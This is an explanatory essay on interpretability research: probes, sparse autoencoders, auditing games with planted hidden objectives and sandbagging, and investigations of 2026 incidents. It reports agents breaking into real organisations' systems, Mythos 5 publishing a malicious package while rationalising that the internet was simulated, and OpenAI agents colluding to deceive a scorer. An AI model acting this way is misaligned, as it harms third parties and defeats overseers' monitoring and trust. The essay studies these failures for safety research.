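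*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident. Models are probably unsure of many answers they get wrong, so the ambiguity may be worst for failures. Two methods of switching neurons off, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

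### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

A circuit is sufficient for an output if it produces that output with every other neuron set to zero. The whole network always qualifies, so researchers look for small circuits. Checking one candidate takes one run of the network, but even 40 neurons have about a trillion subsets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size in a multi-layer perceptron is NP-hard, even for one input. A method that always did this in time polynomial in the network's size would also solve a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no such method exists. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. Many related searches are also hard to approximate, so settling for a circuit slightly larger than the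 smallest does not help in general.

These worst-case results show that any fast method will fail on some networks. They may not apply in practice, because training may produce networks with much more regular structure. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that nobody yet knows enough about trained networks to say which helpful assumptions hold. They also cite experiments in which existing shortcuts disagree or find unfaithful circuits. These experiments suggest that the problem is hard in practice, but a shortcut can also do badly on an easy problem.

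An investigator also rarely needs the smallest circuit. Adolfi and colleagues prove that some more modest searches are feasible, including one for a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it cannot do without. The halving method that located a faulty version of the billing program also works here. The investigator lists the neurons in any order, switches off the first half, and checks whether the output stays the same. If it does, she switches off more neurons, and if not, fewer, halving the range each time. For 12,800 neurons, about 14 runs will find a point where switching off one more neuron changes the output. The neurons still on at that point form the circuit, though some may be superfluous. In the "clean up" example, this search returns $B$ if $A$ comes first in the list and $A$ if $B$ does, so a fast search can still return one of several equally good answers.

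### Standards for a mechanistic claim

Defenders of internal methods can accept most of this and reply that it calls for better tests. Researchers can intervene on a network as often as they like and build as many random copies as they need, which neuroscientists cannot do with brains. Barez and colleagues propose judging every claim on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the scores match the effects of actual interventions? |
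| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the named parts account for? |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new seeds, settings and paraphrases? |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? |
| Human interpretability | Do people predict or repair the model better with the explanation? |

For causal validity, let $M$ be the average strength of the behaviour in the intact network, $M_{-S}$ its strength with the parts $S$ disabled, and $M_S$ its strength with everything except $S$ disabled. Then

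$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{-S}}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_S}{M}$$

On messages containing "clean up", neuron $A$ has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, so something else can produce the same result without it. The two neurons together score 1 on both measures. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such scores with those of the same number of randomly chosen parts, and reporting failures as well as successes. They admit that testing all five dimensions takes a lot of resources and that the thresholds for passing are partly arbitrary.

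Shared benchmarks make methods easier to compare, but they need random controls too. The fact-editing test that nearly random features passed comes from RAVEL, one of the benchmarks that Barez and colleagues list. Held-out prediction tests whether an explanation can predict results that weren't used to produce it, which is harder to pass by accident.

Some published findings do well by these standards. Swapping Texas for California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku produced "Sacramento", and swapping "spider" for "ant" in Sonnet 4.5 produced 6. An arbitrary disturbance would be very unlikely to give those answers. The neuron descriptions of Tigges and colleagues also passed a demanding test, since values predicted from them undid much of the damage from removing neurons. Because neurons are part of the model, these descriptions don't depend on a learned dictionary that could change with the random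 seed. The place-name probe beat its random control, though a probe alone cannot show that the network uses the information.

None of these findings appears to have evidence on all five dimensions, and explanations of actual failures have less evidence than the others. Transluce's repair of the 9.11 error would be more convincing if it were compared with the effect of switching off the same number of random neurons. Sandoval's repair needs a consistent account of what the intervention changed. The explanation of invented facts in Haiku is stronger. An intervention supports it, and anyone with access to the model could test its prediction about moderately familiar names on a few hundred new names without using a dictionary.

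## Does looking inside find more than simpler methods?

An investigator can find a real feature and still learn nothing that a simpler method would have missed. Someone who wants to know whether a model has recognised a harmful request could search a dictionary of features for one that responds to such requests. They could also train a probe on a few thousand examples, or ask another language model to read the request. Since 2025, several teams have compared these methods on the same tasks.

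### Probes against sparse autoencoders

The most common probe is linear. From an activation $h$, it computes the probability that a property is present:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers collect activations from examples with and without the property, then adjust $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for the first group and low for the second. A simpler method sets $w$ to the difference between the two groups' average activations. Either way, using the probe takes one multiplication and one addition per number in the activation, which is so little computation that a company could run it on every request.

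Researchers usually score probes by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen example with the property gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Suppose a probe gives two failing runs scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three successful runs scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The failing run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a failing and a successful run, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

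A probe with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when the property it detects is rare. A probe that catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones has an AUC of at least 0.98. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, only about one in 100 of that probe's alarms will be genuine.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison in which they had expected sparse autoencoders to do best. They tested ways to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. Some requests contained jailbreaks, texts designed to get round a model's refusals. The researchers trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one to repeat an alarming text in capitals. They thought a probe using only a few readable features would ignore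 accidental patterns in the training data, and so cope better with unfamiliar requests.

An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single sparse autoencoder feature could fit the training examples. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so some of the relevant information was missing from the features.

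The sparse autoencoder did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and Smith and colleagues realised that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Even so, they gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in their research, citing similar results from other teams.

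One of those teams, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), tested many more tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets on subjects from grammar to whether a headline made the front page. They looked for an advantage from sparse autoencoder probes under difficult conditions: few training examples, groups of very unequal size, wrong labels, and test examples unlike the training ones. For most of these tests, they imagined a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, picks the best on validation data and uses it on new data. Adding sparse autoencoder probes to the options brought no overall improvement under any of the conditions.

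Their most useful finding may be how easily a weak comparison can exaggerate the advantage of probes on sparse autoencoder features. When all the probes used only the last token of a text, the feature probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2 percent of datasets. That share rose to 19.6 percent when only the feature probes could use every token, and fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could too.

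They also examined why one feature generalised badly. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. An investigator who trusted the feature's label would have missed this failure.

### Reading a concept and changing behaviour

Probes also look inside the model, so these results only favour simple internal methods over elaborate ones. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also included methods that need no access to activations. It tested 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from other researchers' labels for sparse autoencoder features.

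In the detection task, each method had to recognise text containing a concept. In the steering task, it had to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated request. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made the score zero.

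| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on (LoRA) | n/a | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | n/a |

An answer that gets at least 1 on every rating has an overall score of at least 1, so the sparse autoencoder, which averaged 0.165, produced such an answer at most about one time in six. Prompting did so at least 45 percent of the time. Counting words came close to the best detection score without using the model, so the detection task was probably too easy to show much about activations. The linear probe was excellent at detection but nearly useless for steering.

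Wu and colleagues thought that poor labels explained some of the sparse autoencoders' failure. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed this up in *Steering LLMs?* by matching features to the topic tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering then scored close to the fine-tuned add-on but still below prompting.

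This is a substantial correction, but their procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between features and tags. It shows that well-chosen features can steer a model, but it doesn't show that a dictionary will contain the feature an investigator needs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

Peng, Movva and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders on different grounds in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but strong at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. The question-mark feature is a good example, since nobody would have trained a probe for question marks. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by reading the texts on which an ordinary probe was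 most active. A better test of discovery is to hide something in a model and see which investigators find it.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and others try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known such game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Its training data included documents describing these supposed errors, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The model then behaved in whatever ways it had learned that reward models score highly, including ways that its own training had never rewarded.

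Three of the four teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, attacks through the chat interface and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. This is weak evidence for looking inside, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. In follow-up work, searching text by meaning was a good, simple alternative to the sparse autoencoder.

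Four teams and one model were too few to measure reliably how much each tool helped. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and trained 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained some versions on example conversations and others on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them not to confess to it.

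The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most configurations it also had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

The three best tools used only the target model's inputs and outputs. For each tool, a second model wrote many varied prompts, and the investigator saw all the answers. Having the target model continue plain text, without the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. Having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply gave 53.2 percent, and supplying the first words of its reply gave 51.6 percent. These tools probably work because the target model learned to keep its secret mainly when answering as an assistant. Without the second model's prompts, they did no better than chat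 alone.

On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, which counts against the idea that discovery is their strength. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3 percent.

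Weaknesses in the investigator may explain some of this. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which produced good evidence in separate tests often failed to help the agent, because it underused them, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might learn more from the same tools, though it might also ask better questions in the chat.

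*Pando* (2026) tries to separate the benefit of looking inside a model from that of asking it good questions. It gives every method the same record of questions and answers, and varies whether the model explains its behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting matched or beat every internal method. When they were misleading or missing, gradient-based feature attribution helped, but most other internal methods did not. These results suggest that internal access is most useful when a model's own account cannot be trusted.

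Deliberate underperformance is such a case. The game by Taylor and colleagues, in which a blue team could not reliably identify the sandbagging models, also included healthy models with odd habits as decoys. Probes for deception did much better than reading transcripts, but habits such as using double negatives set off false alarms. The most effective way to expose the sandbaggers was to train models on a single correct answer to an evaluation question, which restored every sandbagger's full performance but sometimes improved healthy models too. An evaluator could use this training to measure what a model can do without understanding how the model was hiding its ability.

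### Readable traces of fine-tuning

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find from inside. Researchers usually plant one by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that this can change the model's activations even on text that has nothing to do with the flaw. The method runs the original and fine-tuned models on $N$ = 10,000 random texts and averages the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

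$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of text $i$ in a middle layer. The average difference often indicated the subject of the training data, though it should contain little of interest if fine-tuning affected only relevant inputs. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words read from the difference included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model promoted high-growth stocks instead.

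An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

The likely cause is that all the training examples share a subject. A constant push towards that subject reduces the error on every example, so nothing in training limits it to relevant inputs. When the researchers removed the push, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes made the models learn the intended behaviour less well.

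A flaw that develops during a company's normal training is less likely to leave such a trace, because the examples responsible are mixed with many other kinds. The internal tools in *AuditBench* helped most on models trained on documents about a single behaviour, so part of their success may come from detecting the fine-tuning. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether benefits measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to underperform has no need to reason about it in writing, so reading its reasoning would not reveal the flaw.

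### A web agent that invents page elements

Natural failures avoid the problem of planted traces, but nobody knows the right explanation in advance. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) examines one such failure in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers. The model browsed live websites to complete tasks. At each step, software gave it a list of the actions available on the page and told it to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6 percent were not on the list.

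In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, a used-car dealer. It tried to type into a search box that did not exist instead of clicking the "Shop" link. Many of the invented elements had names like "Search", "Find" or "Explore". The researchers used the logit lens to read the later layers and found such words before the model produced them, sometimes first in Chinese. The model seemed to have formed a general plan and named the element that the plan required, whether or not the page had one.

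The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether an action would be invented. They kept all the actions from one browsing session in the same part of the data, so that the probes could not score well by recognising a session. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, reached an AUC of 0.80, which means it would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one invented and one valid action four times in five. Probes at later positions, where the model was about to name the element, did better.

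Failure can't always be predicted this well. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes baseline tests for a competition in which a probe had to predict whether a model that had solved an olympiad maths problem would also solve altered versions of it. The probe was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69 percent of the time, though both accuracies are uncertain by several percentage points.

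Aghzal and colleagues then steered the web agent, using the direction found by a probe at the point where the model begins to specify an element. This corrected as many as 85 percent of the invented actions but turned 7 percent of the valid ones into invented ones. If those rates held for all the agent's actions, the number invented would fall from 326 per 1,000 to about 96, including 49 that steering failed to correct and 47 that it caused. At the same rates, steering every action would cause more invented actions than it corrected in an agent that invented fewer than about 8 percent of its actions.

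The correction also depended on the format of the list. When the researchers replaced the original JSON with a numbered list, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. The pages and tasks were the same, so the direction was at least partly tied to how the prompt presented the actions, and did not represent only a tendency to invent things.

Attempts to find the responsible components went worse. The researchers amplified the output of each MLP tenfold, one at a time, and separately added noise to each attention head (one of several units that make up a layer's attention). Most of these changes had little effect. Some produced invalid actions, but these were often garbled strings, unlike the sensible names the model invented on its own. The best combined intervention tripled the output of all the attention heads in layer 22 and halved the MLP outputs in layers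 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9 percent of invented actions but broke 2.4 percent of valid ones, which would reduce invalid actions only from 326 to about 313 per 1,000.

Activation patching partly explained the cases where the model wrote "Search". It showed that the list of actions mattered far more than the task description, but not what about a particular list led to "Search". The model also didn't always rely on the list. In about half of the valid steps, it had used the same element earlier and could copy it from its record of past actions.

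The researchers could not reliably construct closely matched pairs of prompts for further patching. When they removed the valid action the model had chosen and ran the model again, it invented an action in only 38 percent of cases and otherwise usually found another valid one. By the next step, the original and altered runs had often reached different pages, leaving little to compare. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help either, because the features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly promoted unrelated words.

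Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the tools let them predict the failure and often prevent it, but did not reveal how the agent chooses its actions. The probe shows that the activations differ between the two outcomes, and steering shows that changing them along one direction affects which outcome occurs. Neither result explains why the model follows the list on one page and ignores it on another. Saying "it follows a general plan instead of the page" restates the pattern in the errors and would not help anyone predict which page will cause the next error, though a pragmatist might accept it as a diagnosis.

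A much simpler detector also exists for this failure. The researchers identified invented actions by checking whether they were on the list, and a few lines of code in the agent's harness could do the same before each action runs. That check would catch every invented action, in any list format, without breaking a valid one. The agent would still have to choose another action, and steering might help it do so. But the study counts an action as fixed if it exists on the page, whether or not it brings the agent closer to finding the car.

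## What investigators established after real incidents

The web agent's invented actions were frequent, mostly harmless and easy to recognise. Rarer and much more serious failures occurred during security tests, when agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests. In the summer of 2026, investigators had to work out why the models had done this, using transcripts that were sometimes thousands of actions long.

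### Four security tests that reached the internet

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three break-ins into real systems by Claude models. In early September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment, which added a fourth incident and examined the first three in depth. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve secret information, the flag. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the error came from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner in these tests, Irregular.

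Even finding the incidents was difficult. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A later search covered 481 million. Software flagged 9.2 million of those for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic was most concerned about the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's task was to hack a fictional company. By its 30th action it had found credentials that gave it access to the real internet, and by about the 70th it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. It expected a simulated user at the fictional company to install the package. It published the package more than a thousand actions later, and 15 outside systems installed it, all of them probably run by security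 companies that scan new software. One system leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter its owner's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 regularly called the internet a simulation. If it believed this, the break-in was a mistake, and the main remedy would be to secure the test environment. If it knew or suspected that the internet was real, the model itself was also a problem.

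### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Anthropic's investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. They showed each tool output from the transcript to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the conversation, and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79 percent of the outputs as real. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated new evidence as real in only three places, about 1 percent of its actions. The reasoning described the evidence as part of the simulation in 72 percent of actions and did not address the question in the other 27 percent.

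One of the three exceptions came at action 81, when the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, but ended by writing that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the fresh copies had not read a prompt ruling out internet access. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should discount a single sign that it is real. The odds after $n$ independent pieces of evidence $E_1, \dots, E_n$ are

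$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)}{P(\text{simulated} \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{simulated})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(E_i \mid \text{real})}{P(E_i \mid \text{simulated})}$$

Suppose the prompt justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the internet is real is then only 2 percent after one piece of evidence, but 56 percent after seven. Many of the model's individual judgements could therefore be reasonable given the prompt, but probably not the same conclusion after hundreds of actions. The actual pieces of evidence were not independent, since a very good simulation would reproduce many of them at once, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

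The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88 percent of answers. The rate was about 15 percent by action 250 and near zero when the model published the package. Some of the changes coincided with compactions, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long transcript with a summary. The rate fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and rose to about 40 percent after the second. Omissions from the summaries may therefore have mattered as much as anything the model found online.

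Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of ordinary answers and in 27 percent of those it was told were private notes. Anthropic thinks the model may suppress such concerns when it addresses people, though asking it to write privately may also suggest to it that there is something to admit. When the model conceded some chance of harm and the investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56 percent of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7 percent. Anthropic points out that contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed.

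### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 went ahead because it believed the internet was simulated, evidence that changed this belief should also have changed its actions. The investigators tested this by adding details that made the systems look more real or more fake, then resampling from two points early in the transcript. At the point where the model was about to commit to the package, evidence of a real system increased the share of samples in which it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11 percent to 88 percent. The share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45 percent.

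A blunter edit had more effect. When the investigators added a line stating that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22 percent of replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

One explanation that fits both results is that the model goes ahead unless it is certain the target is real. Evidence that moves it from "simulated" to "possibly real" would then make no difference. That would be reckless, but the model need not be lying about what it believed. Anthropic found five places where the model responded to signs of a real internet by reasoning that its next step would work either way. None of these came while the model was considering a harmful action, so they support this explanation only weakly.

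Another experiment tested whether the model continued mainly because it had already started. The investigators inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message was the last thing the model read, it stopped in 90 percent of replays. When one of the model's own turns followed the message, it stopped in 55 percent, and when three did, it stopped in 40 percent. Without the message, it never stopped. The message was the same each time, so the model's belief about whether the internet was real cannot easily explain the difference. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found it in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

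Without knowing what causes the momentum, an engineer could have the harness repeat the reminder before every action, though the reminder might stop working after many repetitions. The replays also began mid-attack, after the model had read a long record of its own misbehaviour, which Anthropic warns may have encouraged it to continue.

The rates are less reliable than the differences between them. In a separate experiment that began at the same point but counted something slightly different, Mythos 5 went ahead in about 77 percent of replays instead of 45 percent. Anthropic relied heavily on other language models to grade the results. It has most confidence in comparisons between conditions, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both conditions.

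### Signs of doubt in the activations

Anthropic also examined the model's activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a text description. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word, such as "perhaps", in a large collection of text.

Mythos 5 explicitly referred to its environment as simulated in 234 actions. For 44 of them (19 percent), the descriptions indicated that something was real, although nothing in the nearby text questioned the simulation. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in a matched control.

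Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down. The control makes the second result easier to interpret, but the difference is small and comes from a single transcript. The 19 percent would be more informative if compared with the rate from a run in which the environment really was simulated. These descriptions often contain false claims, and "the network is real" could be one of them.

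The investigators also looked for signs that the model was rationalising when it answered their questions. In 2,430 answers, the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. Such signs appeared repeatedly for 103 of these answers, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that these descriptions may simply reflect the content of the answers, because the model was writing out an argument that it was in a simulation.

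Both tools only read activations, so even a genuine sign of doubt would not show that the doubt influenced the attack. An investigator who found a direction for doubt could test this by strengthening that direction and seeing whether the model stopped.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. The main evidence was that Claude repeatedly wrote this. By September, the company thought it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on the model's statements alone. It said it had done so because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

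Its new account combines biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing, with recklessness, which means persisting with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had described milder versions of both in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

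Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods. It says that researchers have the most experience interpreting them, whereas the results of resampling and interpretability tools depend on how researchers apply them. But experience interpreting a model's text does not make the text faithful, and relying on it led to the mistake in July. Anthropic corrected that mistake mainly by comparing what the model wrote and did under different conditions. The activation readouts supported the correction, but the case against the first explanation would be almost as strong without them.

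The new account is also incomplete. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest, but has some doubt about whether the model's interpretation was entirely genuine. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant and about what it means for a model to hold a belief. They have good evidence about which changes would have stopped the attack at particular points, but much weaker evidence about what the model believed. A search of the model's training did not identify a single cause.

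Automated monitors can make the same mistake as Anthropic did in July. One of the company's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic showed the monitor the messages, tool calls and results without the reasoning, it flagged about 50 percent. But removing the reasoning does not always help. In another of the incidents, the same monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm it was causing.

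### The other incidents

That other incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the real internet while looking for the target. It used about 50,000 tokens to consider whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then tried to enter several neighbouring systems and succeeded with one. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

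This looks much better than Mythos 5's behaviour, but the stop may have been lucky. When the investigators replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of runs. If each further stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.055)^{10} \approx 0.43$$

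and within 500 actions it would be about 94 percent. If the same reasoning decided every stretch, the model might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The model's stated view of its targets clearly affected how often it stopped. Replacing the real company with an invented one reduced the rate of stopping to zero, while starting the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real raised it to 100 percent. A neutral opening raised the rate to 14 percent, so part of the effect of these edits may come from interrupting the model.

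This model was biased too. Fresh copies judged 66 percent of the evidence from its deliberations to be real, while the model itself had judged 31 percent to be real in its reasoning at the time. When questioned, it always admitted at least some bias, but this is weak evidence because it was first told that it had explained away inconvenient results and then asked whether that was biased.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. After failing to break into its practice target, a fictional company, it found a real company with almost the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted a record. It wrote that the website was real. In answers to follow-up questions, it called the company real 89 percent of the time and claimed to be authorised 75 percent of the time, usually on the grounds that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When the investigators asked who had given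 permission, it always answered that nobody had.

The edits support this account. Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's systems in about 69 percent of unedited replays. Adding a registration record that showed a business several years old barely changed the rate, to 67 percent. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23 percent, and nearly all of the remaining interactions involved only reading. A firmer note from the user reduced the rate to zero.

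| Model | What it usually wrote about its targets | Edit with little effect | Edit that stopped the attack in every replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | More signs of a real internet | Statement that the server was live (original route only) |
| Internal research model | Part of a replica | Neutral opening to its reasoning | Opening that said the company was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Record of the company's age | Note from the user forbidding access |

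The three models behaved similarly in similar tests, but the same correction would not have worked for all of them. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so telling it this would have added no information. An investigator who studied only the Opus 4.7 transcript might have recommended clearer rules about permission, while someone who studied only the research model might have recommended clearer evidence of what was real.

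The fourth incident suggests that the lack of a working way to quit was another factor. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task failed because of an error in the harness. The model tried the command seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into another organisation's system, which it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic has examined this case only briefly. However, when investigators replayed the research model's incident with a permitted way to end an impossible task, the model used it in every replay, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A working exit might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents.

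Anthropic believes that none of the incidents in Irregular's tests would have happened if the test environment had been cut off from the internet as intended. But a root cause also has to explain other failures of the same kind, and this configuration error does not. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had given it internet access on purpose.

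Anthropic then tried to reproduce the behaviour in artificial environments. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs of an impossible capture-the-flag task. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent. In every harmful run, the model had concluded, this time correctly, that at least part of its environment was fake. The test therefore shows that the newer models are less likely to take such actions in a simulation, but it is weaker evidence about what they would do on the real internet.

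### OpenAI's agents and the scorer that did not exist

The incident at OpenAI was much larger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while working on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

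In each ExploitGym task, an agent must retrieve a flag by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. ExploitGym's makers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared software repository, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents used the repository as a message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

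Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they spent the next few days trying to deceive the scorer instead of simply submitting the flag. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not included that check in its version, and the flag alone would have earned full marks.

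To find out why they attacked Hugging Face, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour and label every motive in their reasoning. An attacker could have several:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
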